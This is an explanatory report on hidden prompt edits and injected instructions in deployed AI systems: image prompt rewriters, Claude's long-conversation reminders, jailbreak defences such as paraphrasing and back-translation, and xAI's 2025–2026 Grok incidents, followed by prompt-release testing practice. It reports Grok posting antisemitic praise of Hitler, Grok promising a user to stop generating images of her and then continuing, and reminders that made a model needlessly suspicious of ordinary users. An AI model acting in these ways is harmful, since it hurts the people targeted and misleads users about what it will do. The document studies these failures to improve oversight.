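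Friedrich and colleagues also built a rewriter that checks which attributes the context determines. They had a language model complete a sentence about the likely gender and descent of a person, such as a pope, several times and took the majority answer. The rewriter then added suitable attributes to the request. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this method had better precision and recall than every alternative they tried, including one that picked attributes at random. So rewriting can improve variety without Gemini's errors. But single nouns are an easy test, and models did better with words that state a trait, such as "firewoman", than with words that only imply one, such as "pope".

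Image models make historical errors even without a prompt rewriter. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three open models, each showing a person in a stated century or decade doing something timeless, such as farming or listening to music. White people were generally overrepresented, but other groups appeared much more often in some activities, including agriculture and religion. One model, FLUX.1, drew too many men even in cooking scenes. The models also put headphones in the 18th century and laptops in the 1930s. An automated check flagged anachronisms in a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1930s, and this check agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

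The demographic findings are rougher than those on anachronisms. The requests named no country, so there is no single correct depiction of "a person farming in the 17th century", and the researchers compared the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of a plausible population. They present these estimates as a reference point, not a standard of correctness.

Language models now do much of the interpreting for image products, so their judgement of when groups differ matters too. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating all groups alike, and tests whether text models recognise when they should treat groups differently. Its early attempts to improve the models' sense of context were not promising. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports more success with a new method, which gave the best difference-awareness score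 in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The newer study leaves out questions of fact, because a model may get one wrong for lack of historical knowledge even if it recognises that the difference matters. A prompt rewriter can fail for either reason, and retrieving facts helps only if the rewriter recognises that the request calls for them.

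## Adding hidden instructions during a text conversation

Gemini's rewriter changed users' requests. A chatbot provider can instead leave the user's message unchanged and add an instruction next to it partway through the conversation. The model reads this injected instruction before it replies, but the user does not see it.

In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes monitoring conversations as they happen with classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect policy violations. Each classifier detects a specific kind of harm. If one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply, which Anthropic calls response steering. Other added instructions depend only on the conversation reaching a certain length.

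Unlike a fixed system prompt, which applies to everyone from the first message, an injected instruction applies only after something triggers it. It is also milder than blocking, which Anthropic reserves for "a narrow set of cases", so it is useful when the provider has only a weak suspicion. Someone who asks for a program that sends 10,000 emails may be a spammer or may run a newsletter, and an added instruction can make the model ask which before it helps.

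### Where the added text goes

The provider can add hidden instructions to the system prompt, at the front of the model's input, or at the end, after the latest message. Adding them to the system prompt takes more computation because providers store the work a model has already done on the unchanged beginning of a conversation, and any edit there makes the stored work useless. For example, if a provider adds 500 tokens to the system prompt of a 50,000-token conversation, the model has to process all 50,500 tokens. If the provider adds them at the end, the model processes only those 500 and the new message.

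A reminder is also likely to have the most effect at the end of the conversation. Because models tend to drift from their system prompt in long sessions, Pydantic, which makes tools for developers, offers software that restates the original guidance at intervals or when a condition is met. Earlier replies also make the guidance harder to follow. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a test in which Claude continues real conversations where users had talked about suicide or other mental health struggles. Claude treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

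But text at the end may have too little authority. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats anything in a user's message as coming from the user. Developers can now add a separate system message late in a conversation. It outranks the user's messages and leaves the stored work intact. The smaller models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may still ignore such a message if it comes right after a tool's output, because their training against injected commands makes them distrust text in that position.

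### Claude's long-conversation reminder

In 2025, users of the Claude app discovered that Anthropic was attaching a reminder to their messages in long conversations. The copies they posted are about 500 words long. Under the main instructions, which Fitzgerald quotes in *The Long Conversation Problem*, Claude should never begin a reply by praising a question or idea, and should look critically at theories instead of automatically agreeing with them. It should watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. It should also give honest feedback even if the user would rather not hear it.

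Anthropic gave the reason in its published system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5: "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." According to the prompts, Anthropic adds the reminder to the end of the person's message, and Claude should follow it if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

That explanation covers only part of the text. Sonnet 4.5's published prompt already contained the passage on mania and psychosis, almost word for word, but no ban on praise and no general instruction to criticise theories. If Sonnet 4.5 received the same reminder that users had posted, the reminder added new rules mid-conversation as well as repeating old ones. A user would then have noticed a change in the model's manner even if it had forgotten none of its original instructions.

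The contents suggest that Anthropic was also worried about chatbots that go along with a user's delusions. The worry is reasonable, but *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) finds that a long conversation history makes some models less safe with delusional beliefs and others safer. A reminder that one model needs may therefore make another colder without making it safer.

Anthropic has kept the reminder but changed the instructions around it. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the published prompt for that model, lists six reminders that Claude might receive. Judging by their names, the other five include reminders about images, hacking, ethics and intellectual property. Unlike Sonnet 4.5's prompt, it also tells Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. This addresses a common complaint, though Anthropic did not link the two. *Prompt sistem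 Claude Opus 5* (2026) still listed all six in November 2026.

It is less clear whether Anthropic softened the reminder itself. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a site about relationships with AI companions, reports second-hand that the company toned it down considerably after a petition in late 2025. The published prompts name the reminder but don't quote it, so they can't be used to check this.

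### What goes wrong

**The model may take the added text for the user's words.** The text sits inside the user's message, which is presumably why Anthropic's prompts explain who wrote it. There seems to be no well-documented public case of Claude making this mistake with the reminder. Users can also forge a reminder by typing the same tags that Anthropic uses. In the Opus 4.5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, so Claude should be wary of any tagged text that would do so. A forged reminder that tightened the restrictions could still work, but it would mostly inconvenience the user who pasted it.

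**The model may mention the text.** Claude's app can show users the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and the reminder appeared there. Fitzgerald quotes a user who said that every sufficiently long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. In *Truncating warnings*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an assistant described a hidden message it received whenever software replaced the early part of a long chat with a summary. The assistant quoted the order at the end of the message, written in capitals, not to acknowledge it. The only evidence for this message is the assistant's own account, and models sometimes invent such messages.

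**The model may treat an ordinary user with suspicion.** Mary Vale of Codependent AI writes that at 3 a.m. one night in September 2025, she was in a vulnerable state and talking to a companion character played by Claude. Claude dropped the character, suggested that her attachment to it might be a delusion and recommended professional help. The next morning she explained the arrangement, and Claude accepted it. The following month, by her account, she and Claude were reading Anthropic's usage policy together when an injected instruction told Claude to treat her as potentially malicious.

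Her account is weak evidence about the reminder. She wrote part of the post in the voice of her AI companion, and she says the first episode involved Sonnet 4.5, although it happened before September 10 and that model's identifier is dated September 29. Claude's fixed prompt could have produced the same reply. A stranger reading the conversation might also have thought Claude's caution was sensible.

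The general complaint is more convincing given how few users seem to have symptoms of psychosis or mania. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a critical essay on these measures, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users send messages that indicate these conditions, and argues that the true figure must be at least ten times higher. If it is 0.7%, and the symptoms are equally common in long conversations, a reminder triggered by length alone would reach about 140 users without them for each one who has them. Even if the symptoms were ten times as common in long conversations, 93% of the people it reached would not have them. A classifier could target the reminders more narrowly, but it would miss some of the people who need help.

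**The model may repeat the same caution.** If the software adds a 500-word reminder to each of 20 messages and keeps the old copies, the model's input will contain 10,000 words of reminders. Anthropic now lets developers add reminders that disappear from the input after the next user message. This keeps copies from accumulating, but a new one each turn can still prompt the model to repeat its warning. A developer could avoid that by having the software check whether the model has already raised the concern.

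The closest public example of repetition has not been shown to involve a reminder. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of people on Reddit had complained about Claude's unprompted advice to go to bed, and that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the cause. The behavior looks like the result of a badly written wellbeing reminder, but training could also produce it.

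### Shorter and more specific reminders

A reminder does not have to repeat every rule. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes an experiment with several kinds of reminder for chatbots that play a character in a conversation about a school day. One repeats the full description of the character, and another only asks the model to remember the description in its system prompt and keep following it. The experiment tries both on a fixed schedule and adaptively. In another version, a second model monitors the conversation and writes two to four sentences of guidance tailored to it.

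The short version has an advantage for safety rules because it can't add a rule that the system prompt doesn't contain. Tailored guidance could avoid warning a novelist about psychosis, but the monitoring model's mistakes would go directly into the conversation.

Developers can test any of these with the method Anthropic uses for conversations that have already drifted. They would have the model continue a set of worrying conversations and a set of ordinary long ones, each with and without the reminder, and compare the replies. The ordinary set matters most because complaints about Claude's reminder came largely from people who thought they had given no cause for concern.

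### Rewording the user's message

Researchers have also tried to defend against jailbreaks by changing the user's text. The main proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly of historical interest, because the models they were meant to protect are now obsolete.

The mildest of them wraps the request in extra text, as Xie and colleagues' self-reminders did, at little cost to ordinary tasks.

Paraphrasing goes further by having a second model reword the request, so that the main model sees only the new version. This breaks attacks that depend on an exact string, such as a run of apparently meaningless characters that a program has found by trial and error. It does little against a harmful request in plain English, because a faithful paraphrase is still harmful. It also interferes with any task that depends on exact wording, including work with poems, quotations and computer code. If someone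 asks whether "its" or "it's" is right in a sentence, the paraphrase may correct the sentence first, and the main model will then find nothing wrong. Hidden rewriting caused a similar problem for people trying to get a particular picture from DALL·E 3.

Back-translation avoids most of this damage by working from the answer:

1. The main model drafts an answer to the original request.
2. A second model reads only the draft and guesses what request would have led to it.
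3. The main model receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original draft.

A disguised request for malware may produce a draft that is plainly malware, and the request guessed from that draft is then openly a request for malware. When an ordinary user's request passes, the model answers the original wording, with no loss of quality. The method requires two more model calls for each message, and it leads to false refusals when the second model guesses badly. For example, a worried homeowner's question might produce a draft about how burglars open locks, and the second model might guess that a burglar had asked.

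### Is it honest?

A user who types a question assumes that the model is responding to that question. If the provider has added an instruction, the model is also responding to words the user did not write and cannot see. When the model's tone suddenly changes, the user may think something they said caused it.

One reply is that all safeguards are hidden from users. Companies don't show users the training examples that taught a model to refuse, or their filter settings. Fitzgerald, though angry about Anthropic's reminder, partly agrees. He thinks the reminder did damage because it was visible, and that safety measures belong in the background.

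This reply is fairly convincing for training and fixed prompts, which apply to every user alike. It is less convincing when the provider adds an instruction because of something about a particular user, since the instruction may contain a suspicion that the user has no chance to correct. Ordering the model not to mention the instruction makes this worse, because the model then has to evade a direct question about it. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* argues that if the provider suspects someone strongly enough, it should end the chat instead. That would be more open, but wrongly ending a conversation does more harm than a wary reply, especially to someone in distress. The essay also concedes that insiders may know of problems that justify the injections.

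Disclosure would meet most of the objection, and Fitzgerald himself asks for clear information, consent and the ability to opt out. The instructions can still stay in the background if users are told they exist but don't have to read them in the middle of their work. Anthropic already discloses some of this. Its *Our approach to user safety* tells users that detection models flag content and that filters may block replies, and the published prompts name the six reminders. Anthropic could go further by publishing the reminders' wording and explaining what triggers each one.

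The app could also show a short notice when an added instruction affects a reply, with a way to report a mistake. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic displayed a banner that directed people to reliable voting information. It is also fairly open about rerouting, in which a safeguard passes a query to a different model. When a question meant for Claude Fable 5 goes to Opus 5 instead, Opus 5 can use an explanation in its system prompt to tell a confused user that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

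When a classifier triggers the hidden instructions, someone trying to get malware could reword the request until the notice stopped appearing, so a provider has reason to delay the notice or leave it vague. When a reminder depends only on the conversation's length, an attacker learns nothing from the notice, and the provider could publish the reminder in full. The provider could also let users turn off the parts about tone, such as the ban on praise, while keeping the instructions about a mental health crisis.

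## What edits to Grok's system prompt did in 2025

Three changes to Grok's system prompt caused scandals in 2025. In February, Grok ignored sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, and in July it praised Hitler. Outsiders can link several of Grok's failures to particular instructions because xAI has published some of the sentences it blamed for bad replies. Google, by contrast, did not publish the hidden text behind Gemini's false historical images.

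### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February. Within days, users found that it named Trump when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such questions and promised a permanent repair later, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

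That weekend, users discovered another edit, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". When users asked who spread the most misinformation, with Grok's reasoning visible, the reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name either man. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once, but by the morning of Sunday, February 23, Grok was naming Trump again. The edit's start time is not public, so it may have been live for longer than the day or two in which people noticed it.

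Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed a recruit from OpenAI who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that he denied Musk was involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working. Users could find the line only because xAI had left the prompt readable, which supports his view, but xAI's own staff had not caught it. The Decoder reports that a review before a larger update missed the edit, which is a different failure from an employee skipping review.

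Removing the line did not permanently restore the old answers. In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 the question again, and both replied that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. New training, a filter or different search results could explain the new answers.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

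On X, the social network that Musk owns, users can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI changed the prompt for these replies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok then began to discuss claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a wrestling match, a baseball player's earnings, or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that there is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

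xAI gave a start time for the edit but no end time. It had restored the earlier prompt by May 16, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so the edit lasted about two days at most.

xAI did not quote the added line. It said only that the line directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated its policies and values. A line that describes how to treat a subject without saying when it applies can lead the model to raise that subject anywhere. That is a plausible reading of what happened, but Grok's own statements do not help to confirm it. It told some users that it had orders to treat the genocide as real, and told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

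An xAI employee made the change, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The company did not name the person, but it admitted that the edit had got around its existing review process. It also made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
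- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Neowin (2025) made a common mistake in describing the first of these as the first time a frontier AI company had made its prompts public. Anthropic had released the prompt for Claude 3 in 2024, and the news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* lists both Anthropic and xAI as companies that had published their prompts.

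The day after the edit, Grok also said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, on the grounds that people can manipulate numbers for political reasons. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the edit, which, by Grok's account, told it to question mainstream narratives. But the approved prompt that xAI published soon afterwards also described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. That instruction applies equally to a newspaper column and to the documentary record of the Holocaust, so the approved prompt could have produced the same answer. By May 21, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

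### July: two changes, 31 hours apart

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The table lists the events that followed, in Pacific time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, July 6, 4:01 PM | xAI adds lines to Grok's public prompt, including one that permits "politically incorrect" claims |
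| Monday, July 7, about 11 PM | An update to other code revives a set of old instructions |
| Tuesday, July 8, morning | xAI staff notice bad replies |
| Tuesday, July 8, about 3:13 PM | xAI switches off Grok's replies on X |
| July 8 or 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt |
| Friday, July 11, late evening | xAI apologizes and blames the code update |
| Saturday, July 12 | A similar "politically incorrect" line returns |

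(Quiroz-Gutierrez's source dated the public edit to Monday, but the published history puts it on Sunday.)

The worst posts came on July 8. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it wrongly identified her as Steinberg and added "every damn time", a stock antisemitic comment on Jewish surnames. Another user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler and, when asked why, described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler". According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

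Many accounts treat the public edit and the code update as a single event, or confuse the July incident with the one in May. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) write that xAI blamed the July incident on "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

### The case for blaming the public prompt

The lines added on July 6 told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". By Tuesday morning, at least one user said that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed Grok's shift to the right to the new prompt. But the old instructions had been live for almost nine hours by that Tuesday morning, so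 they may have influenced such replies too.

Grok's July answers also contradicted those it had given in June. Jackson (2025) notes in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Criticised for Antisemitism Rhetoric and Disability Slur* that Grok's June answers had called claims of Jewish control over the media antisemitic and described a slur against disabled people as largely unacceptable. Its July answers criticized Jewish "overrepresentation" among studio executives and called the slur acceptable outside harassment or abuse.

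A New York Times experiment isolates the effect of the published prompts much better. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarizes the results. With the May prompt, Grok declined to choose when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

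In the experiment, a few published lines changed Grok's stated politics, though its answers on social questions such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The experiment can't show whether the July 6 lines alone would have made Grok praise Hitler, because standard survey questions are very different from a hostile thread on X and the published prompts did not contain the revived instructions.

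Grok also posted an antisemitic reply after Musk announced an improvement on Friday but before xAI published the new prompt lines on Sunday, so those lines may not explain it. The news report *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* describes the exchange, in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominated the film studios and linked this to "progressive ideologies". The improvement may have included changes that xAI did not publish, or the live prompt may have changed before the public copy. Grok may also have been capable of such replies before these changes.

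### The case for blaming the revived instructions

xAI's own explanation was that the code update had triggered "an unintended action" that appended the old instructions to Grok's input. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched off the replies. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing instructions to see which ones mattered. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it named three:

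- Grok is blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in its reply.
- Grok should answer as a person would and be engaging, without repeating what the post has already said.

xAI said these lines had led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to follow a post's tone had also led it to favor agreement with earlier posts over a responsible answer or a refusal.

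The timing supports this explanation. Grok had the new public prompt for 31 hours before the code update, and its praise of Hitler came after the update. The revived text also looks old, because it contains the "extremely skeptical" wording from the prompt that xAI published in May. When xAI restored permission for politically incorrect claims on July 12, coverage of the new prompt described a political slant but no second outburst. This comparison is imperfect, since Musk had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9 and xAI had rebuilt the system around it.

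xAI's findings are also open to doubt because the company investigated itself and gave no figures from its ablations, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Willison, a programmer, points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts, so outsiders can't check when xAI last used it or for which product.

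### How matching a post's tone can produce extremism

None of the three lines is an instruction to be antisemitic. An employee who reviewed them would probably object to the one about offending people but approve the other two, because matching someone's tone is often part of good conversation, such as when they are joking or in mourning.

The instruction to "reflect the tone of the post" lets whoever wrote the post set Grok's tone, whereas an instruction such as "be polite" fixes the tone in advance. Following it means answering a friendly question about a recipe in a friendly way, and a joke about gassing Jews in the same spirit as the joke. The instruction hierarchy doesn't prevent this, because the company's own prompt let strangers' posts determine how Grok should speak.

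The other lines removed some of what might have restrained Grok. A model that would normally refuse to continue a racist joke was now told not to worry about giving offense and to be "engaging", which a refusal rarely is. The ban on repeating information may have made the replies worse, because a reply that agrees with a hateful post without repeating it has to add something new. xAI did not make that last point, and confirming it would require testing the line on its own.

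Grok's replies then became part of the threads it was reading. After it wrote "every damn time", that remark was in its context when the next user asked a question, so the tone it was meant to match was now partly its own. Users who wanted an outrageous answer could ask a series of leading questions, each starting from a more extreme position. On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits this pattern.

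Mirroring does not explain every case, because Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, and the user who asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot may not have said anything antisemitic. In that case, the instruction to reply "just like a human" may have mattered more. Grok's training data included posts from X, where some people respond to Jewish surnames in exactly those words.

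An instruction like this works well on ordinary posts, so a test that used only those would not expose the problem. Testers would also have to include hateful posts and continue each thread for several turns.

### Whether both changes contributed

Both changes could easily have contributed. The code update added old instructions to a prompt that already permitted politically incorrect claims, so Grok had both sets of instructions for the whole 16 hours. The two sets encouraged similar behavior, but only the public one required claims to be well substantiated.

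xAI's ablations don't rule this out. If removing the three lines stopped the hateful replies, then those lines were necessary under the conditions of the test. They may still have needed the public lines to have their full effect. Separating the two would take four versions of Grok, with neither change, each change alone, and both together, all replying to the same threads. xAI has the old prompts and the threads, but it has not published such a comparison.

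The revived instructions were probably the main trigger on July 8. The public edit had already made Grok more willing to take provocative political positions, and probably made the outburst worse. The early reply about Hollywood suggests that some of the problem existed before either change.

### What became of the promises made in May

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, but only in part. Reporters found the July 6 lines within a day, and the dated history on GitHub later let the Times rerun the old prompts. But the lines that xAI itself blamed were missing from the public record. Willison notes that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommends that every deployed change should appear there automatically. Even an automatic copy would have to include text that other code adds to the prompt, or it would have missed the revived instructions too.

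The promise of a review that staff could not bypass is harder to judge. Nobody seems to have evaded a review in July. The instructions came back through a change to other code, so a strict check on edits to the prompt file could have worked as promised and still missed them. The lines permitting politically incorrect claims were xAI's official text, and a review offers no protection against a line that the reviewers approve. The members of Congress asked xAI to tell them by August 11 what checks it had introduced since May and whether it had seen signs of antisemitism before either update.

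xAI said in its July statement that it normally tests Grok before a release, including with the kinds of people who use X. It did not say whether it had run those tests on the code update or whether the update had passed them.

Round-the-clock monitoring did not catch the problem quickly. The update went live at about 11 PM, and xAI says its staff noticed bad replies the next morning. If that means between 6 AM and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours. Grok kept posting for at least three more hours before xAI switched it off, which xAI says it did because abusive use was increasing. The company could have disabled the replies first and looked for the responsible lines afterwards.

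After the July incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's responses, and said it had added monitoring and checks before release. It also promised again to publish the new prompt.

### More edits in the same month

xAI kept changing the text. According to heise online, in *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, the Times found that the first update after the outburst moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. Neumann and colleagues list the edits to the prompt for replies on X. On July 12, xAI restored permission to be politically incorrect. On July 15, it removed a passage that praised Grok's dry humor, allowed vulgarity and told it never to "parrot the crap from context". The same edit told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or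 xAI, after users had noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions.

The passage about context looks like a direct fix for the mirroring problem, and it lasted three days at most. By then, xAI had also published instructions telling Grok not to engage directly with users trying to manipulate or provoke it, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. In those instructions, xAI still encouraged politically incorrect claims but now asked for empirical evidence instead of anecdotes.

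### The sexualized images of 2026

In late December 2025, Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on X, for example by putting a woman in a transparent bikini. The nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. Fortune (2026) reports that about 400 of them (2%) showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty of these showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

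Some reporting did connect the images to Grok's published safety instructions. These prohibited helping anyone who "clearly" intended to create sexual material involving children, and gave this rule priority over all others. But they also told Grok to "assume good intent", to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, and not to take "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* argues that these instructions could make abusive images more likely. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes further, arguing that merely placing "teenage" and "girl" next to "underage" may have made the model associate them.

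The lines look like an attempt to reduce false refusals, since people often call adult women girls. A rule about ambiguous words that is reasonable for written questions can be dangerous for an image generator, where a wrong guess about someone's age can produce a sexual picture of a child.

Still, neither article tested Grok with and without the lines, and there are reasons to think the lines explain only part of what happened. xAI had last updated the instructions about two months before the reports, while the surge began in late December. Most of the people in the altered images were adult women, so a rule about age would not apply to them. A request to put "her" in a bikini contains none of the disputed words, so Grok would have to judge the person's age from the photograph. Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that she had no view into Grok's internal safety systems. Other outsiders don't either,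 because the published prompt does not show what filters xAI applied to photographs or finished images.

PBS also interviewed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who had asked Grok to stop altering pictures of her. Grok confirmed that she did not consent and said it would stop producing the images, but it continued to produce them. A chatbot's promise in one reply doesn't change its weights or system prompt, so it doesn't affect what the next user gets.

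xAI was slower to act than in 2025. X's first official response blamed users and threatened to suspend them, without announcing any repair, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use the separate editing button. On January 14, it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing. Lawfare notes that these measures came a full two weeks into the controversy and that some users could still get around them.

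Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for between five days and about three weeks. Regulators in Britain, Ireland and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general. In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Using someone's photograph in this way can be unlawful whichever part of the system failed, so a regulator can make such a finding without determining how much the prompt contributed.

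## Reviewing, releasing and withdrawing a prompt change

In May 2025, an xAI employee bypassed the company's review and put bad instructions into the public version of Grok. In July, an update to other code brought back bad instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. To prevent both kinds of failure, a company has to control the complete text that the model receives, whoever or whatever changes it. Most of the steps that software teams already follow to release code also work for prompts.

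### The steps in order

1. Store every version of the prompt and name one person who answers for it. The stored copy should include anything that other programs add. If software compares the live prompt with the approved copy and raises an alarm when they differ, it will catch both an unauthorised line and a revived one. Each version also needs a note explaining the change. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects and found that developers had documented only 21.9% of them in the messages that accompany code changes. Some of those messages said no more than "Tweak prompts".
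2. Have a second person review the change, and make the software reject any edit without that approval. A reviewer can catch a rule that doesn't say when it applies, or one that contradicts an older rule. Review does not help when the reviewer shares the author's blind spot, and reading alone may not be enough. A developer in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) described comparing versions as largely "manual comparison and eyeballing".
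3. Run a fixed set of tests before release. This catches a rise in harmful compliance or false refusals, and the return of faults that the company has already repaired once. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. The tests look for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal, and ignore harmless differences in wording.
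4. Release the change to a small share of traffic, such as 1%. This catches failures that are too rare for the test set, and failures on requests that no tester thought of.
5. Monitor the new version against the old one, using complaints, refusal rates, automatic classifiers and a sample of answers that people read. Monitoring catches gradual changes, and also sudden ones that begin when nobody has edited the prompt.
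6. Rehearse the rollback. A rehearsal can reveal that the old text is missing, that it no longer works with the current model, or that the only employee who can restore it is asleep.

In the third step, a single overall score can hide a serious fault. If 20 of 1,000 tests are about self-harm, and the model goes from passing all 20 to passing 12, the overall score drops by less than one percentage point. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping tests by type of risk and blocking any update that misses standards set in advance. In the paper's exploratory trials on several model versions, tests of specific risks found declines that the overall scores missed. The paper is written for companies that rent a model from a provider, and the provider may update the model without changing the version name. These companies should also run their tests on a schedule,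 because a prompt may start to work differently even if they haven't changed it.

Rerunning every test is expensive for a team that releases changes continuously, so *CASPER* (2026) looks for groups of tests that a particular change is likely to affect. Running those tests first is sensible, but the team should still run the whole set before a full release, because a safety instruction can change answers that have nothing to do with safety.

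### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a new prompt produces no failures in 3,000 tests. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, after a large number of tests, n, without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n.

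A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would escape these tests about 74% of the time, since

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about 100 times a day in a product that gives a million answers a day. Testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A small release can supply those numbers. In the same product, 1% of traffic is 10,000 answers a day, so the failure has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. About three users would get a bad answer in those three days, compared with about 300 in a full release. But the company will learn of the failure only if its monitoring detects one bad answer among thousands of good ones.

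The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same ten questions test little beyond those ten questions. Single-question tests can't reveal faults that appear only after several turns, as some of Grok's did.

Testers can get more out of each request by sampling many answers to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of answers that show a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability, p. A request that looks safe after one answer may still have a p of 1 in 500. They convert p into a score,

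ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that, for the riskiest requests, the score rises predictably with the number of requests, n:

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

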